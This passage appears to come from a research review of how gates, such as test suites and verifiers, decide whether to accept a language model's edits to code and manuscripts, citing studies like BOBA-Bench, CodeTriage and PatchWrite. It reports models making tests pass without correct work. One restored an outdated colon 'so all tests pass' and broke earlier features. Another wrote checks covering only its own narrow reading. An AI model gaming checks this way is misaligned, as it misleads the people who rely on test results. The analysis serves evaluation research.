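When Claude edited Codex's programs, it made 26 repairs and 5 breakages. A gate that blocked all five breakages but also six of the repairs would reduce the net gain from 21 to 20. Gating therefore matters most when the drafts are good and the editor is poor, as when a weaker model edits a stronger one's work.

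### The same drafts with and without a gate

McAndrews provides the closest comparison. In one condition, the editor revised every program, including those that already passed the tests. In the other, it left a program alone once the tests passed. The table shows how many of the 164 HumanEval problems were solved, based on single runs.

| Writer and editor | Drafts | One pass over every program | One pass over failing programs only |
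|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, edited by Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 63 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, editing itself | 76 | 69 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, editing itself | 132 | 125 | 136 |

The same writer and editor went from a loss to a gain. In the runs that revised every program, the editors broke 62%, 43% and 14% of the correct drafts in the three rows. The coding model broke the smallest share, and it also had the least room to improve because most of its drafts already worked.

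However, the experiment used the same tests to stop the editing and to compute the final scores. The tests therefore could not miss any breakage that affected the scores, so the result shows the most that such a rule can achieve. With ordinary tests, the editor would also have left unrepaired every faulty program that passed them.

In two studies of text, a model decided which changes to accept. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) trained a gate to accept or reject the changes that language models made to text read from scanned pages. The gate improved the overall results of every model it was tried on, including two whose edits were not in its training data, but it made those two models' results slightly worse on one English dataset. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), models revised their own writing and an automatic verifier chose which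 revisions to keep. A separate critic model preferred about 70% of the accepted revisions to the drafts, but it also preferred about 51% of the revisions the verifier had rejected.

No published study appears to compare gated and ungated editing where a weaker model edits a stronger model's code. Such a comparison would not need many new model runs. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a design in which a model revises every answer once, and researchers then use the saved versions to calculate what would have happened under each rule for accepting revisions. Xiang and colleagues released all their drafts and edited programs, and contest problems usually come with a few example inputs and outputs. Researchers could run the programs on those examples to count how many of Codex's 13 breakages a simple gate would have caught.

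### Errors that the available tests miss

A strong model has often already run the available tests and fixed whatever failed, so its draft passes them all and any remaining errors are ones they don't detect. A gate that only requires an edit to pass these tests will accept a correct repair of such an error, but it will also accept a wrong repair if the damage is in code the tests don't exercise. A stricter gate could require the edit to pass a test that the draft failed, but if the draft failed none, that gate would reject every edit, including the good ones.

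In BOBA-Bench, 59% of the failures that agents submitted as finished work came after the agent ran tests and they all passed. Cuadron and Gupta also sampled 300 failures and 300 correct submissions by five models. The last test run had passed before 78% of the failures and 73% of the correct submissions, so a passing run was almost no help in telling whether the work was right.

Testing only the new feature is not enough either. Among the first failures in each chain, 38.5% passed every hidden test of the new request and failed only because they broke earlier behavior, so a check that ran just the new tests would have accepted them.

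In the Ansible case from Imbue's trial, a check that ran only the existing tests would have selected Sonnet's large rewrite of the SELinux patch over Opus's draft. The rewrite passed one more test of existing behavior than the draft, but it broke the requested change.

The mechanical rule described earlier gives a rough measure of how much damage can get past a gate. It was in effect a gated editor, because it deleted code only when the available tests still passed without that code, yet it broke about 11% of working patches. If the writer is right 95% of the time, an editor with that breakage rate would break more patches than it fixed, even if it repaired every faulty one.

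Out-of-date tests can lead an editor to break working features. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a method for writing out lists. Two of the project's visible tests still expected a colon that an earlier request had removed. Fable confirmed that both tests had been failing before it started, but restored the colon anyway "so all tests pass". All the visible tests then passed, but two features from earlier requests stopped working.

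### Tests written by the editor

If the available tests cover too little, the editor could write more. But a test reflects what its writer thinks the program should do, so an editor that has misunderstood the task can repeat its mistake in the tests.

Suppose an editor deletes the guard in the median function as unnecessary and adds a test that expects an empty list to cause an error. The original function fails this test and the edited one passes it. This looks like evidence of a repair, so the strict gate would accept the edit.

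GPT-5.6 made a similar mistake in BOBA-Bench. One request was for three Python decorators, which are labels attached to functions, and each had to work alone. The next request was for them to work together. GPT-5.6 concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. Its own checks passed because they covered only the combined use. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed, and they kept failing for the rest of the chain.

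A model that writes tests without seeing the code avoids copying the code's mistakes into them, but it can still misread the request. In the earlier BOBA-Bench experiment, such tests often rejected the developers' correct code, so requiring repairs to pass them would often block good repairs.

The model making the repair must also be unable to change the tests used to check its work. The repair messages in BOBA-Bench included an instruction to agents not to modify or create test files. A script can keep any such changes from affecting the result by running its own copy of the tests.

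### Giving the small model a narrower job

A weak model can do useful work without writing code. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CodeTriage, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters chooses which repair to try next. A larger model reads the test output, diagnoses the failure and describes several possible edits. The small model ranks these descriptions, and the larger model writes the program for the top-ranked edit. The search ends if that program passes the full test suite.

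The small model estimates how likely each edit is to lead to a fix within one more revision, within two, and so on. If F(m) is the chance of a fix within m revisions and b is the number of revisions still allowed on that branch, the edit's score is the average:

score = (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(b)) / b

Suppose three revisions are left, and each edit is scored by averaging its chances of having succeeded by the first, second and third. An edit with a 50% chance of working at once and no chance later scores 0.5. An edit whose chances are 10%, 40% and 70% scores 0.4, so it ranks lower even though it is more likely to succeed eventually. Averaging favors early fixes, which saves money.

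On 5,001 faulty programs, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.5 revisions to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best existing method and 16.5 for choosing at random. When Sharony and colleagues hid the descriptions of the edits from the small model, the number of revisions rose by 22%, so the model made some use of what each edit proposed. CodeTriage's advantage was much smaller with 11 larger models whose repairs had not been part of its training. With up to 16 revisions allowed, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and the best existing method solved 83.8%.

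A bad ranking in this system wastes a revision but can't break a correct program, because the search continues until a program passes every test and then stops. In ordinary use, however, a program with an error that the tests miss would also end the search.

Another option is to let the model edit but limit how much it can change. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) applies this to scientific manuscripts in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The model may replace one block of up to 40 lines. The system keeps the edit only if the document still compiles, every citation is in a list of known sources, and every reported number is in the experiment's log. Yang is affiliated with the company that sells the writing tool that PatchWrite runs in.

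Yang put eight kinds of fault into 24 short manuscripts and asked Qwen3.7-plus to repair them. The system accepted 144 of the 192 edits. In the other 48, the model had tried to delete the faulty line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. These lines were placeholders and invalid commands, so deleting them would have been right. Deleting lines this way would be dangerous, though, if a model mistook a needed safeguard for the fault.

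After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments, the system accepted all 192 edits. The number of faults fixed rose from 135 to 163 because the system no longer rejected a quarter of the attempts, although the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. Most of the remaining failures were invalid commands that the model had turned into harmless comments, which still counted as faults under Yang's strict check.

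When an edit is invalid or fails the checks, PatchWrite drops the restriction and rewrites the whole section, which is the risk the restriction was meant to remove. A valid edit can still be wrong. In one case, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one from elsewhere in the manuscript. The system accepted the edit because the source was on the approved list, but the citation belonged to a different claim.
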